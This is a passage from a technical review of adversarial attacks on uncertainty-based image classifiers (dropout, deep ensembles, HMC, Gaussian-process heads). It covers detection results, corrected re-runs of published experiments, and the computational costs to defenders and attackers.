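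This is the most direct evidence against ensembles here, and it comes from much larger images than those in MNIST or CIFAR-10. It isn't quite a test of detecting adversarial images, because the wrong predictions are the network's ordinary mistakes. Arce and colleagues point out that the attacker needs the true labels to know which predictions to make more confident. This requirement is modest, because someone attacking a particular image will usually know what it shows.

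*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls attacks that lower the uncertainty *over-confidence* attacks and those that raise it *under-confidence* attacks. Neither type necessarily requires the true label. The paper also describes work by Obadinma and colleagues that includes both types, along with an attack that gives each image a random confidence goal. The random-goal attack does less damage but is harder to notice because it produces a more natural spread of confidence.

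Under-confidence attacks matter because a detector can fail by rejecting too many images. If an attacker makes ordinary images look uncertain, the system will reject correct predictions or send them to a person for review. The operator might respond by raising the uncertainty threshold, but that would let through more misclassified images with moderate uncertainty.

Arce and colleagues attacked the uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST. They raised the predictive entropy of digits by moving the average prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes. They also lowered the entropy of letters, which MNIST does not contain, by moving the prediction towards certainty in one class. An $L_2$ change of 0.5 nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two groups. This is about a quarter of the distance that Carlini and Wagner needed to change a digit's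 label on an undefended network.

Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. This fits the earlier argument that a confident average prediction requires nearly all the sampled models to agree, while an uncertain one requires only some of them to change their answers. The result slightly favors the detector, since an attacker must lower uncertainty to evade it. However, the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each. The paper also reports an attack on a deep ensemble's entropy using nearly the same method, but shows the result only as a plot.

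In a simple regression problem they found a limit on under-confidence attacks. With two independent inputs, noise variance 1 and $n$ training points, the predictive variance at distance $d$ from the centre of the data is roughly

$$1 + \frac{d^2}{n+1}.$$

To raise the variance to 4, an attacker would have to move an input to a distance of about 5.7 if there are ten training points, but about 55 if there are a thousand. Images give the attacker more options. Carlini and Wagner noted that the pixels near the border of MNIST images are nearly always zero, so the training data barely constrain how a model responds when those pixels change. Small changes there may be enough to make sampled models disagree.

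Uncertainty can also help an attacker find errors. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, changed images to increase the dropout variance, reasoning that a network makes more mistakes where it is uncertain. Combining the gradient of the variance with the gradient of the ordinary loss raised the attack's success rate from 82.6% to 85.4% on MNIST, from 82.9% to 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 88.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. A dropout detector might easily catch the resulting images, because the attack seeks high variance. But the method also shows that the variance has a usable gradient, which an attacker could instead follow to lower the variance.

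### Bayesian networks trained on attacked images

Since a detector that withstands every attack would also yield a robust classifier, by Tramèr's reduction, one approach is to make the classifier itself more robust. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, do this by treating the attack as random. They describe the attacker by a distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over the altered images that could result from a clean image $x$ and a network with weights $\theta$. Training then maximises

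$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\Big[\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{p(x'_n \mid x_n, \theta)}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x'_n, \theta)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

This is the variational objective from earlier, with random attacked images in place of clean ones. It reduces to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues if the attacker always chooses the worst image, the prior over the weights is flat, and training produces a single set of weights.

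The simplest of the attackers tested takes one gradient step and adds Gaussian noise. Another picks at random between plain noise and one-step attacks on three losses. A third is a separate neural network that learns to produce damaging changes while the classifier trains.

They also tested two defences that don't change training and are applied when an image arrives. These treat the image as an altered version of an unknown clean one. Both defences average the network's predictions for the training images, weighting each image by how likely the attacker would be to turn it into the one received. The "offline" version counts every sampled set of network weights equally, while the "online" version favours sets that better explain the received image.

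The table gives accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, with an $L_2$ limit of 2. The entropy attack is designed to make the prediction as uncertain as possible.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 1 step | PGD, 50 steps | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Bayesian network | 96 | 32 | 6 | 89 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 79 |
| Noisy one-step attacks and clean images | 96 | 81 | 67 | 93 |
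| Mixture of attacks and noise | 97 | 86 | 70 | 94 |
| Learned attacker and clean images | 96 | 81 | 60 | 93 |
| Offline reconstruction | 87 | 80 | 77 | 86 |
| Online reconstruction | 89 | 83 | 81 | 88 |

Training on the mixture raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 6% to 70% with no loss on clean digits. The network still mislabelled 30% of attacked digits, which leaves many errors to detect. The advantage over standard adversarial training is less convincing. Arce and colleagues used one-step attacks for the standard training, and the resulting network labelled only 87% of clean digits correctly, 9 points below the undefended network, so it was probably a poor example of the method.

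The reconstruction defences have the highest accuracy under PGD, but 50 steps lowered it hardly more than one step did. For the network trained on the mixture, the extra steps lowered accuracy by 16 points. The small difference for the reconstruction defences could mean that they work, or that the attack got stuck for one of the reasons that Athalye and colleagues describe. These defences also use a random subset of the training images to save memory, so a thorough attack would average its gradient over many subsets.

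The log likelihoods suggest that many of the remaining mistakes are not uncertain enough to reject, which accuracy alone can't show. Under 50-step PGD, the average log likelihood for the network trained on the mixture was −2.88, worse than the −2.30 it would get by giving every digit the same probability. Since 70% of its predictions were right and presumably had log likelihoods near zero, the probability of the true digit must have been around one in ten thousand in a typical mistake. It seems more likely that the network gave most of the remaining probability to a single wrong digit than that it spread it over several.

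Arce and colleagues tested rejection directly. They mixed equal numbers of digits and clothing pictures, kept the half with the lowest predictive entropy and measured accuracy on what remained. The networks trained on the mixture and on the learned attacker did best at every attack strength. The clothing pictures were attacked to lower their entropy, but the digits were attacked with the two-stage PGD+ method, which is meant to cause an error and then raise the entropy. The test did not include an attack designed to give a digit both a wrong label and low entropy, a combination that is harder to detect.

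## Published results re-run with corrected code

A detector's performance on small images such as handwritten digits is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary photographs, so Smith and Gal tested dropout uncertainty on photographs of cats and dogs. They reported that mutual information could detect attacks that predictive entropy missed. In 2024, Feng and colleagues corrected several errors in the code for this experiment and found no evidence that either score detected attacks. They also found related errors in the code for Carbone and colleagues' experiments, which had seemed to show that Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks.

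### Cats and dogs with a fine-tuned ResNet

Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new layer trained to choose between cat and dog. Dropout switched off half of the features at random in each of 20 passes. The earlier layers had no dropout, so they produced the same features every time.

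Because dropout is applied in only one place, the earlier one-layer formula applies to the difference between the two logits, up to a constant factor. An unfamiliar photograph can therefore raise the variance only if it more strongly activates the features that the last layer relies on.

The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method, a version of BIM that keeps part of the direction of its earlier steps. The negatives were clean test photographs and photographs with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the ROC-AUC with dropout on and an $L_\infty$ limit of 5 on a 0–255 scale.

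| Attack | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 | 90.0% |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 91.7% |
| FGSM | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 | 56.3% |

Doubling the limit to 10 changed little. Mutual information seemed to be of some use in detecting the iterative attacks but almost none in detecting FGSM. The 0.557 score for FGSM included images that hadn't fooled the network, and without them the score was no better than guessing.

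A BIM image had higher predictive entropy than a negative in only 7% of pairs, so a detector that rejected images with unusually low entropy would have reached a ROC-AUC of 0.929, well above that of mutual information. Smith and Gal suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the model. The two ROC-AUC values together imply that in at least 65% of pairs, the attacked image had lower entropy than the negative but higher mutual information. For many negatives, the network must therefore have split its probability between cat and dog in much the same way on every pass, which would be odd for clear photographs of cats and dogs.

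Smith and Gal also concluded that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but in their results BIM changed more labels with dropout on (90.0%) than with the same weights and dropout off (75.7%). Averaging the dropout passes also made the network less accurate, possibly because the dropout rate was high. Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, and they acknowledged that attacks too small for a person to see could still succeed.

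### How the errors could have distorted the result

The most damaging error probably concerned the noisy negatives. Before a photograph enters this ResNet, the software subtracts an average colour, so pixel values run from about −120 to 150. The code then clipped the noisy images to a range from 0 to 1, so −40 became 0 and 60 became 1. On the network's input range of about 270, the result is a nearly uniform grey picture, whatever the original showed.

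Feng and colleagues found that these grey pictures had very low epistemic uncertainty, which made them easy to tell apart from attacked photographs. If half the negatives were grey pictures and all of them scored below every attacked image, an overall ROC-AUC of 0.728 would require only 0.456 against the clean photographs, which is worse than guessing. The grey pictures might also explain the strange entropy results, because a network could easily give such a picture equal probabilities of being a cat and a dog on every pass.

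Another error involved batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, the network calculates both from the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values. Smith and Gal's code left the network in training mode, probably because the same software switch turns dropout on. The code also processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. With a standard deviation of 1, a feature value of 5 becomes 0 in a batch whose average is 5, but 2 in a batch whose average is 3. An image's uncertainty score could therefore depend on which group it came from, information that a detector in use would not have.

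It is hard to predict whether this error raised or lowered the ROC-AUC. Feng and colleagues report that fixing the normalisation made the effect of the clipping even larger. Dividing by the tiny spread within a batch of almost identical grey images may have magnified the differences between them and partly hidden the effect of the clipping.

The remaining error was in the attack. Standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax to them, but the dropout network already returned probabilities, so the code applied softmax twice. With two classes, a probability $p$ for the correct label becomes

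$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)}},$$

which always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Feng and colleagues point out that this weakens attacks in general, but it probably made little difference here. With two classes, the altered loss still falls whenever $p$ rises, so its gradient has the same sign as the correct one, and FGSM and BIM use only the sign. BIM's success rate of 90% also suggests that the attack was working.

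After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy, the share of correct labels among the images left after the detector rejects the most uncertain ones. Selective accuracy should rise as a working detector rejects more images. Under ten-step PGD, which is close to the original BIM attack, it stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than chance. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

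With 40 steps the detector did even worse, although the gradients began to shrink towards zero. Feng and colleagues avoided this by first attacking the network with dropout off, then taking 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. This reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector. They give no ROC-AUC for the corrected code, so we don't know what the 0.728 should have been. But the flat curves are strong evidence against the original conclusion, because they appeared under nearly the same attack, with no attempt to evade the detector.

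### Carbone and colleagues' networks under a corrected attack

Carbone and colleagues had proved that the gradients cancel in an ideal Bayesian network, and they tested whether real networks had the same protection. They trained networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and with variational inference. They then attacked 500 test images with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, averaging the gradient over 250 sampled networks. After 15 steps of PGD on MNIST, the HMC network labelled 97.0% of digits correctly and the variational one 93.8%.

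Random attacks, which don't use gradients, often reduced accuracy more than gradient-based attacks did. Shifting each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, random shifts reduced the variational network's accuracy to 74.4%, while PGD left it at 91.6%. Carbone and colleagues attributed this to vanished gradients, as their theorem predicts. But a faulty attack would produce the same pattern, and Athalye and colleagues list successful random search as a symptom of misleading gradients.

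Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. One was that it averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of attacking the averaged prediction. Another was that it applied softmax twice, which does more harm with ten classes than with two. With ten classes, the second softmax keeps the loss between 1.46 and 2.46, when it should range from zero to infinity, and can change the direction of the gradient.

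The third fault was that the networks produced such large logits that many gradients were rounded to exactly zero. If the correct label's logit leads by 200, the next most likely label has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, but 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would fool the network.

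To fix this, Feng and colleagues scaled the logits down by a factor of 100 while computing the attack. This reduces a lead of 200 to 2 and raises the rival class's probability to about 0.12. They then tested the attacked images on the original network, without the scaling, so the errors below are from that network. The table gives accuracy on MNIST.

| Network and attack | Reported | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
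| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrected code doesn't explain the whole difference, because Feng and colleagues also raised the attack's size limit from 0.1 to 0.3 and the number of PGD steps from 15 to 40. The larger limit is standard for MNIST, but it makes the attack much easier. Another Bayesian defence, whose code had the same softmax and averaging errors, gives some idea of their effect alone. An HMC network tested with that code had 40% accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images at a limit of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

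*Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) also gave an early sign that gradient attacks were missing adversarial images within the smaller limit. Yuan, working with Wicker and Laurenti, who had also co-written Carbone and colleagues' paper, tried a genetic algorithm on MNIST with a limit of 0.1. The algorithm uses no gradient. It starts with a set of random changes to the image, favours those that raise the loss most, combines them, alters some of the results at random, and repeats the process.

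The genetic algorithm made HMC networks misclassify up to 40% of the images that they had still classified correctly after PGD. If PGD had left 95% of the digits correctly labelled, that would reduce accuracy to 57%. The comparison somewhat favours the genetic algorithm, because PGD took only five steps. But Yuan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one, and PGD images computed on the imitation were considerably more effective against the HMC network than those computed on the HMC network directly. This is another symptom that Athalye and colleagues describe. The HMC networks still withstood these attacks much better than ordinary networks usually do.

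Bortolussi and colleagues, the same six people as Carbone and colleagues, reported lower figures in a February 2024 version of their paper, two months before the audit. With a different MNIST network and a limit of 0.1, PGD failed on 86.4% of images after HMC training, 50.8% after variational inference and 33.4% after ordinary training. HMC still did much better than the other two methods at this smaller limit, but variational inference had lost most of its apparent robustness.

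They also tested an attack that estimates the gradient from small differences in the network's output, and it too worked less well on Bayesian networks. This is weak support, because Yuan and colleagues had already found that the same kind of attack was no better than PGD against HMC networks. If a slight change to a pixel barely changes the output, an estimate based on small changes has the same problem as an exact gradient.

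At the usual limit of 0.3, the new HMC network that Feng and colleagues trained was clearly not robust. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. At smaller limits, they found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks, although accuracy varied greatly with the random seed and training settings. These results are hard to reconcile with the advantage that Bortolussi and colleagues report for Bayesian networks, but the two groups tested different networks. These experiments no longer support applying the theorem to real networks, although they do not refute the theorem itself.

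The audit also covered a 2021 training method by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues. Their attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network instead of the average, and took steps far larger than the size limit. On MNIST with a limit of 0.16, fixing the attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

Most of Feng and colleagues' recommendations follow from these mistakes. They advise evaluators to freeze the normalisation layers but leave dropout on, apply softmax only once, and watch for gradients that fall to zero. They also suggest raising the limit on perturbation size until the attack succeeds. If it never does, evaluators should look for misleading gradients, then attack an ordinary network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed samples. If PGD still fails, they suggest AutoAttack. These checks would not have caught the clipped negative values in the cats-and-dogs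 experiment, but someone might have noticed them by displaying a few of the images.

### Average selective accuracy and PGD+

The old experiments used different networks and attacks, so correcting them can show that a claim lacks support but not how the methods compare. Feng and colleagues therefore tested four kinds of Bayesian network under the same conditions. Besides dropout and HMC, they included standard variational inference, which gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, and function-space variational inference, which optimises a distribution over the network's outputs. They did not include a Gaussian-process head or a deep ensemble, so the results don't show how dropout compares with either.

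Half the test images were clean and half were attacked. The detector used predictive entropy because mutual information had shown no advantage in the cats-and-dogs re-run. The summary score, average selective accuracy, is selective accuracy averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

Suppose half the images are attacked, and the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, so accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, and accuracy reaches 100% once half of all the images are rejected. The worst detector rejects the clean images first, and accuracy falls to 0%. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50%. Feng and colleagues give the scores as 87.5% for the perfect detector, 12.5% for the worst and 50% for random rejection.

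The first two figures are slightly wrong because they treat the curves as straight lines up to the halfway point. When a perfect detector has rejected 25 images out of 100, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 67%, not the 75% a straight line would give. The correct limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%. Scores can go higher if the model still classifies many of the attacked images correctly, as it often does with FGSM.

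Feng and colleagues also designed a two-stage attack called PGD+. It uses 40 steps to try to change the predicted label, then another 40 to lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the original size limit. It starts from the network's own prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. In their trials, this worked better than using all 80 steps to change the label or optimising a weighted sum of the two goals. Lowering the entropy after the label has changed usually makes the network more confident in the wrong answer, but if the first stage fails, the second may make it more confident in the right one.

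### Four Bayesian methods under the same attacks

The size limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, standard variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, function-space variational | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
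| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, standard variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Dropout's 77.0% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 reflects some ability to detect errors, but less than it seems. The network correctly labelled 94.1% of clean images and 26.5% of FGSM images, so rejecting images at random would have scored about 60%. A perfect detector would have scored about 91%.

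Under PGD, dropout's score fell to 22.9%, far below chance, although the attack aimed only to change the label. The detector was mostly rejecting clean images and keeping attacked ones. Feinman and colleagues saw the same failure when they continued BIM past the decision boundary, but here it occurred on a ResNet-18 with a standard attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit left the score at 99.4%, almost the same as for clean images alone, so the size of the change to the images can't explain the drop.

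PGD+, which also targets the uncertainty, lowered the CIFAR-10 score only slightly, to 19.7%, because the score under PGD was already low. On MNIST, dropout scored a little higher under PGD+ than under PGD. Ordinary PGD may therefore be enough to evade a dropout detector based on predictive entropy. Mutual information might have done better on CIFAR-10, since it gives more weight to small disagreements between confident predictions, but this test didn't include it.

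The same networks also lost their ability to recognise unfamiliar pictures when an attacker could adjust the pictures repeatedly. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with house numbers from SVHN, which have no correct label in CIFAR-10. They then lowered the uncertainty of the house numbers with PGD, which adjusts each image many times. Dropout's score fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, the lowest it could be if the network labelled all the CIFAR-10 images correctly. FGSM, which adjusts each image once, lowered it only to 75.3%.

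HMC was the only method to stay above chance under PGD+, scoring 60.2% on MNIST. It classified only about half a per cent of PGD images correctly, which was as poor as dropout, so its advantage came from better uncertainty estimates and not from resisting the attack. This fits Gal and Smith's finding that dropout has confident "holes" where HMC is uncertain. But HMC fell below chance on Fashion-MNIST, and its MNIST network had only about 100,000 parameters. Feng and colleagues could not train larger networks with HMC without something close to a supercomputer, so nobody can tell from these results whether HMC would keep this advantage in a network large enough for ordinary photographs.

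## What each method costs to train and run

Dropout, ensembles and Gaussian-process heads, unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, all work on networks large enough to classify ordinary photographs, but they differ greatly in how much computation and memory they need. One forward pass of the base network on one image is a convenient unit of computation for comparing them. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, one pass takes about 4 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), and the weights take up about 100 MB.

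The table assumes a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features before its last layer and a Gaussian-process head with 1,000 inducing points.

| Method | Training runs | Units per image | Memory, in sets of weights | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout, 30 passes | 1 | 30 | 1 | None if it already uses dropout |
| Dropout before the last layer, 30 passes | 1 | Just over 1 | 1 | One dropout layer |
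| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Gaussian-process head, 10 classes | 1 | Just over 1 | 1.5 | New last layer and loss |
| Gaussian-process head, 1,000 classes | 1 | 1.25 | 40 | New last layer and loss |

### Dropout and ensembles

Thirty dropout passes cost 30 units only if dropout starts near the beginning of the network. Suppose the layers after the first dropout layer account for a fraction $f$ of the computation. The system can compute everything before them once and repeat only the rest, so $T$ passes cost

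$$(1-f) + Tf$$

units. With dropout only before the last layer, as in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network, $f$ is tiny. Going from 2,048 features to 10 classes takes about 20,000 multiply-adds, so 30 passes take about 600,000, less than 0.02% of a unit. The program has to store the features to get this saving, because calling the whole model 30 times still costs 30 units. The cheap version also can't react to anything that the features leave out.

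The same formula applies to Deng and colleagues' ensemble, which copies only the last few layers. The last three convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 account for about 5% of the computation, so 20 copies of them would use about two units per image. They would need about four times the memory of a single network, because these layers contain a larger share of the weights than of the computation.

A full ensemble needs the most computation during training. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each training image takes about as much as three forward passes. Feng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 dropout network by going through the 50,000 training images 200 times, which is equivalent to about 30 million forward passes. Training five such networks would take the equivalent of 150 million. But a five-member ensemble then needs only five forward passes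 per prediction, compared with 30 full passes for dropout, so it makes up the difference after about 4.8 million images and may need less computation overall in a busy system.

The optional adversarial training that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe at least doubles the training computation, since every image needs another forward and backward pass. The ensemble's members don't interact, so separate machines can train them at the same time. Five machines can also run five members in parallel and return a prediction in roughly the time one member takes, although the total computation stays the same.

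Several variants reduce the storage or training required. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has a million weights and each member adds only 2,000 numbers, so five members need about 1.01 million numbers instead of 5 million. But *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, points out that methods of this kind still need several forward passes, so running five members still takes about five units of computation. Saving snapshots from a single training run avoids the extra training, but in Fort and colleagues' test, snapshots disagreed less than half as much on unfamiliar images as separately trained networks did.

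### Exact Gaussian processes and inducing points

An exact Gaussian process needs the kernel value for every pair of training images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these values form a matrix of 2.5 billion numbers, which takes 20 GB in double precision (eight bytes each). The standard way to solve equations with this matrix takes about $N^3/3$ multiply-adds, or 42 trillion. This is only about 10,000 units, so it is practical to do once on the features of a trained network.

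An exact Gaussian process becomes impractical when it is trained together with the network. Every training step changes the features, so an exact method would have to recompute them for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then solve the equations again. This would take at least 60,000 units of computation per step, compared with about 384 for an ordinary step on a batch of 128 images. On larger datasets, solving the equations even once is unrealistic. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the matrix would take up 13 TB, and solving the equations would take about 17,000 times as much computation as for CIFAR-10.

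Feng and colleagues note that newer methods have extended exact inference to larger datasets, but that classification still needs approximations, with no guarantee that the result is close to the exact posterior.

Inducing points remove the dependence on $N$ at prediction time. With 1,000 points, 2,048 features and 10 classes, the head has three things to compute:

- the kernel value between the new image and each inducing point, which takes $1{,}000 \times 2{,}048$, or about 2 million, multiply-adds;
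- a variance for each class from a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ table, which takes 1 million per class and 10 million in all;
- a mean for each class, which takes only 10,000 in all.

The total is about 12 million, or 0.3% of a unit. Training also takes little computation, because inverting the kernel matrix of the inducing points takes less than a tenth of a unit per step. The practical difficulty may be getting training to work at all. On CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues had to start with an ordinary last layer and switch to the Gaussian process later.

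With 1,000 classes, the variances alone take a billion multiply-adds, and the head needs about a quarter of a unit. Memory grows faster. Each class's table takes 4 MB in single precision, so all 1,000 need 4 GB, about 40 times as much as the ResNet-50. During training, a common optimiser such as Adam also stores a gradient and two running averages for every number it adjusts, which brings the total to about 16 GB. Storing only half of each symmetric table would halve these figures.

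The 2022 SNGP paper calls variational Gaussian processes and some other heads "computationally prohibitive" for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. This arithmetic suggests that training memory is a bigger obstacle than prediction time. If all the classes share one table, the head needs only about 4 million multiply-adds and 4 MB for the table, but it can no longer give each class its own variance.

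SNGP avoids most of the training computation. It learns only the means by gradient descent and builds its variance tables in one pass through the data at the end, so the work grows linearly with the number of images. The original paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), recommends trying several limits on the spectral norm and keeping the smallest that doesn't hurt accuracy. Each limit needs its own training run, which the usual description of SNGP as a single run leaves out. The limit for the paper's image classifier was 6, well above the value of 1 needed to guarantee that different images keep different features.

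### Measured latencies

The 2020 paper also timed the methods on a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with many features per layer. Dropout used ten passes and the ensemble used ten networks. The table gives the time per image in milliseconds, followed in brackets by that time as a multiple of the single network's.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.91 | 5.20 |
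| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.10 (6.9) | 46.79 (9.0) |
| Deep ensemble | 38.10 (9.7) | 42.06 (8.1) |
| Spectral normalisation only | 5.20 (1.3) | 6.20 (1.2) |
| Gaussian-process head only | 5.58 (1.4) | 6.82 (1.3) |
| SNGP | 6.25 (1.6) | 6.94 (1.3) |

The paper's latency tables omit the hardware, so the ratios are more useful than the times. Ten dropout passes or ten ensemble networks took between seven and ten times as long as one, close to the tenfold increase expected from the number of passes. Dropout was faster than the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but slower on CIFAR-100, so neither was consistently faster for the same number of passes.

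SNGP took 40% longer, which is more than its extra arithmetic can explain. Its head has 1,024 random features and needs about 11 million multiply-adds with ten classes. Spectral normalisation shouldn't add any time after training, because the weights no longer change and could be rescaled once in advance. The extra time probably comes from software overhead, since starting even a small operation takes time. The timings are also noisy. The single network took a third longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although only the size of its last layer differs.

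*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from 2026, still describes SNGP's cost as close to that of a single pass.

 

That is fair next to a tenfold increase, even if prediction took the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 passes when measured. The survey adds that SNGP by default doesn't sample at prediction time and instead uses a formula that shrinks the logits when the variance is high. The formula returns only averaged probabilities, so a detector can compute predictive entropy from them but not mutual information. Sampling from the head would provide both, and it takes little compute because it needs no further passes through the network.

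More computation doesn't always give better uncertainty estimates. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting images it was likely to mislabel. A deep ensemble clearly beat it at recognising images very different from the training set, but neither task involved adversarial images.

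### The attacker's bill

Feng and colleagues' PGD attack takes 40 steps and averages over ten sampled networks at each step, so it needs 400 forward and 400 backward passes per image. A backward pass takes only about as much compute as a forward pass, because the attacker needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. The attack therefore takes about 800 units of compute, and PGD+, with 80 steps, takes about 1,600. At the 3.91 milliseconds per unit from the CIFAR-10 timings, PGD would take about 3 seconds per image and PGD+ about 6.

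The defender can't make an attack take much more computation by drawing more samples. Feng and colleagues' models averaged 100 samples for each prediction, but ten per step were enough for the attack. Attacking an ensemble of five takes less computation, at 200 passes for 40 steps, because the attacker can compute its gradient exactly. Attacking a Gaussian-process head on a single network takes only about 40 passes. These figures assume that 40 steps are enough, which nobody has shown for every method.

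The defender also uses compute on every image, while the attacker uses it only on the attacked ones. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, running 30 dropout passes per image instead of one takes the defender 290,000 extra units of compute. Running PGD+ on the 10 adversarial images takes the attacker 16,000 units.

Finding the smallest change takes much more computation. The Carlini–Wagner attack can take 10,000 steps for each candidate value of its constant $c$. With ten dropout masks, each candidate takes 200,000 units, or about 13 minutes at the same speed. This is still feasible for a single valuable image.

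An attacker who has to alter live video may not have enough time for the computation. At 25 frames a second, each frame allows 40 milliseconds, enough for about ten units. An attacker without the model's weights may also have to train a substitute, which would take about 30 million units for a network like Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. That is as much computation as running PGD+ on nearly 19,000 images, but the attacker has to train the substitute only once.

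For most other attackers, a few seconds per image is no obstacle. The computing time is more likely to discourage researchers, who have to attack a whole test set. Running PGD+ on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about 16 million units, more than half the number needed to train the network. This gives researchers a reason to use fewer steps or samples, which can make a detector look stronger than it is.

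## Where the comparisons are unequal

Researchers have rarely tested dropout, ensembles and Gaussian processes with the same attack, base network and score, so a difference between two published results may come from the experimental setups rather than the methods.

### Attacks of different strength

Directly comparing results can be misleading, as two MNIST experiments show. Carlini and Wagner had to raise the average $L_2$ change from 2.05 to 3.68 to defeat dropout, an increase of 1.63. Bradshaw and colleagues found an increase of 0.529 for their Gaussian-process hybrid, but their pixel scale is twice as wide, so the increase is about 0.26 on Carlini and Wagner's scale. A direct comparison therefore makes dropout seem to add about six times as much protection as the hybrid.

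The two attacks had different goals. Carlini and Wagner's images had to get one particular wrong label and pass the detector, while Bradshaw and colleagues accepted any wrong label and had no detector to evade. The second task is easier and needs a smaller change to the image, which biases the comparison towards dropout. The hybrid's average also leaves out the 381 images on which the attack failed. If those were the hardest images to alter, leaving them out makes the hybrid look even weaker.

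The table gives the most demanding attack that each method faced in the studies discussed so far.

| Method | Most demanding attack | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Changes the label and keeps uncertainty low | MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Gaussian process without a network | Changes the label and keeps uncertainty low | Two-class problems with 750 training examples |
| Gaussian-process head on a deep network | Changes the label only | MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
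| Deep ensemble | Changes the uncertainty only | ImageNet |

Dropout has the worst record partly because it has had the hardest tests. The gaps in the other rows are not evidence of robustness, and a successful attack does not prove that a technique is useless. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and three co-authors circumvented 13 defences. They accept that some versions of those techniques may improve robustness, but call for a strong adaptive test before anyone claims it.

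Transferred attacks can also be too weak to show differences between the methods. Bradshaw and colleagues computed Carlini–Wagner digits on an ordinary network, and the Gaussian process hybrid mislabelled only 0.9% of them, compared with 0.7% of clean digits. But a deeper ordinary network, with no Gaussian process, mislabelled only 0.3% of the same attacked digits. The attack stops just past the decision boundary of the network it targets, so its images seldom cross another network's boundary. Carlini and colleagues recommend transferring images that the source model labels wrongly with high confidence, preferably ones that fool several source models.

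### What the failed attacks on the hybrid mean

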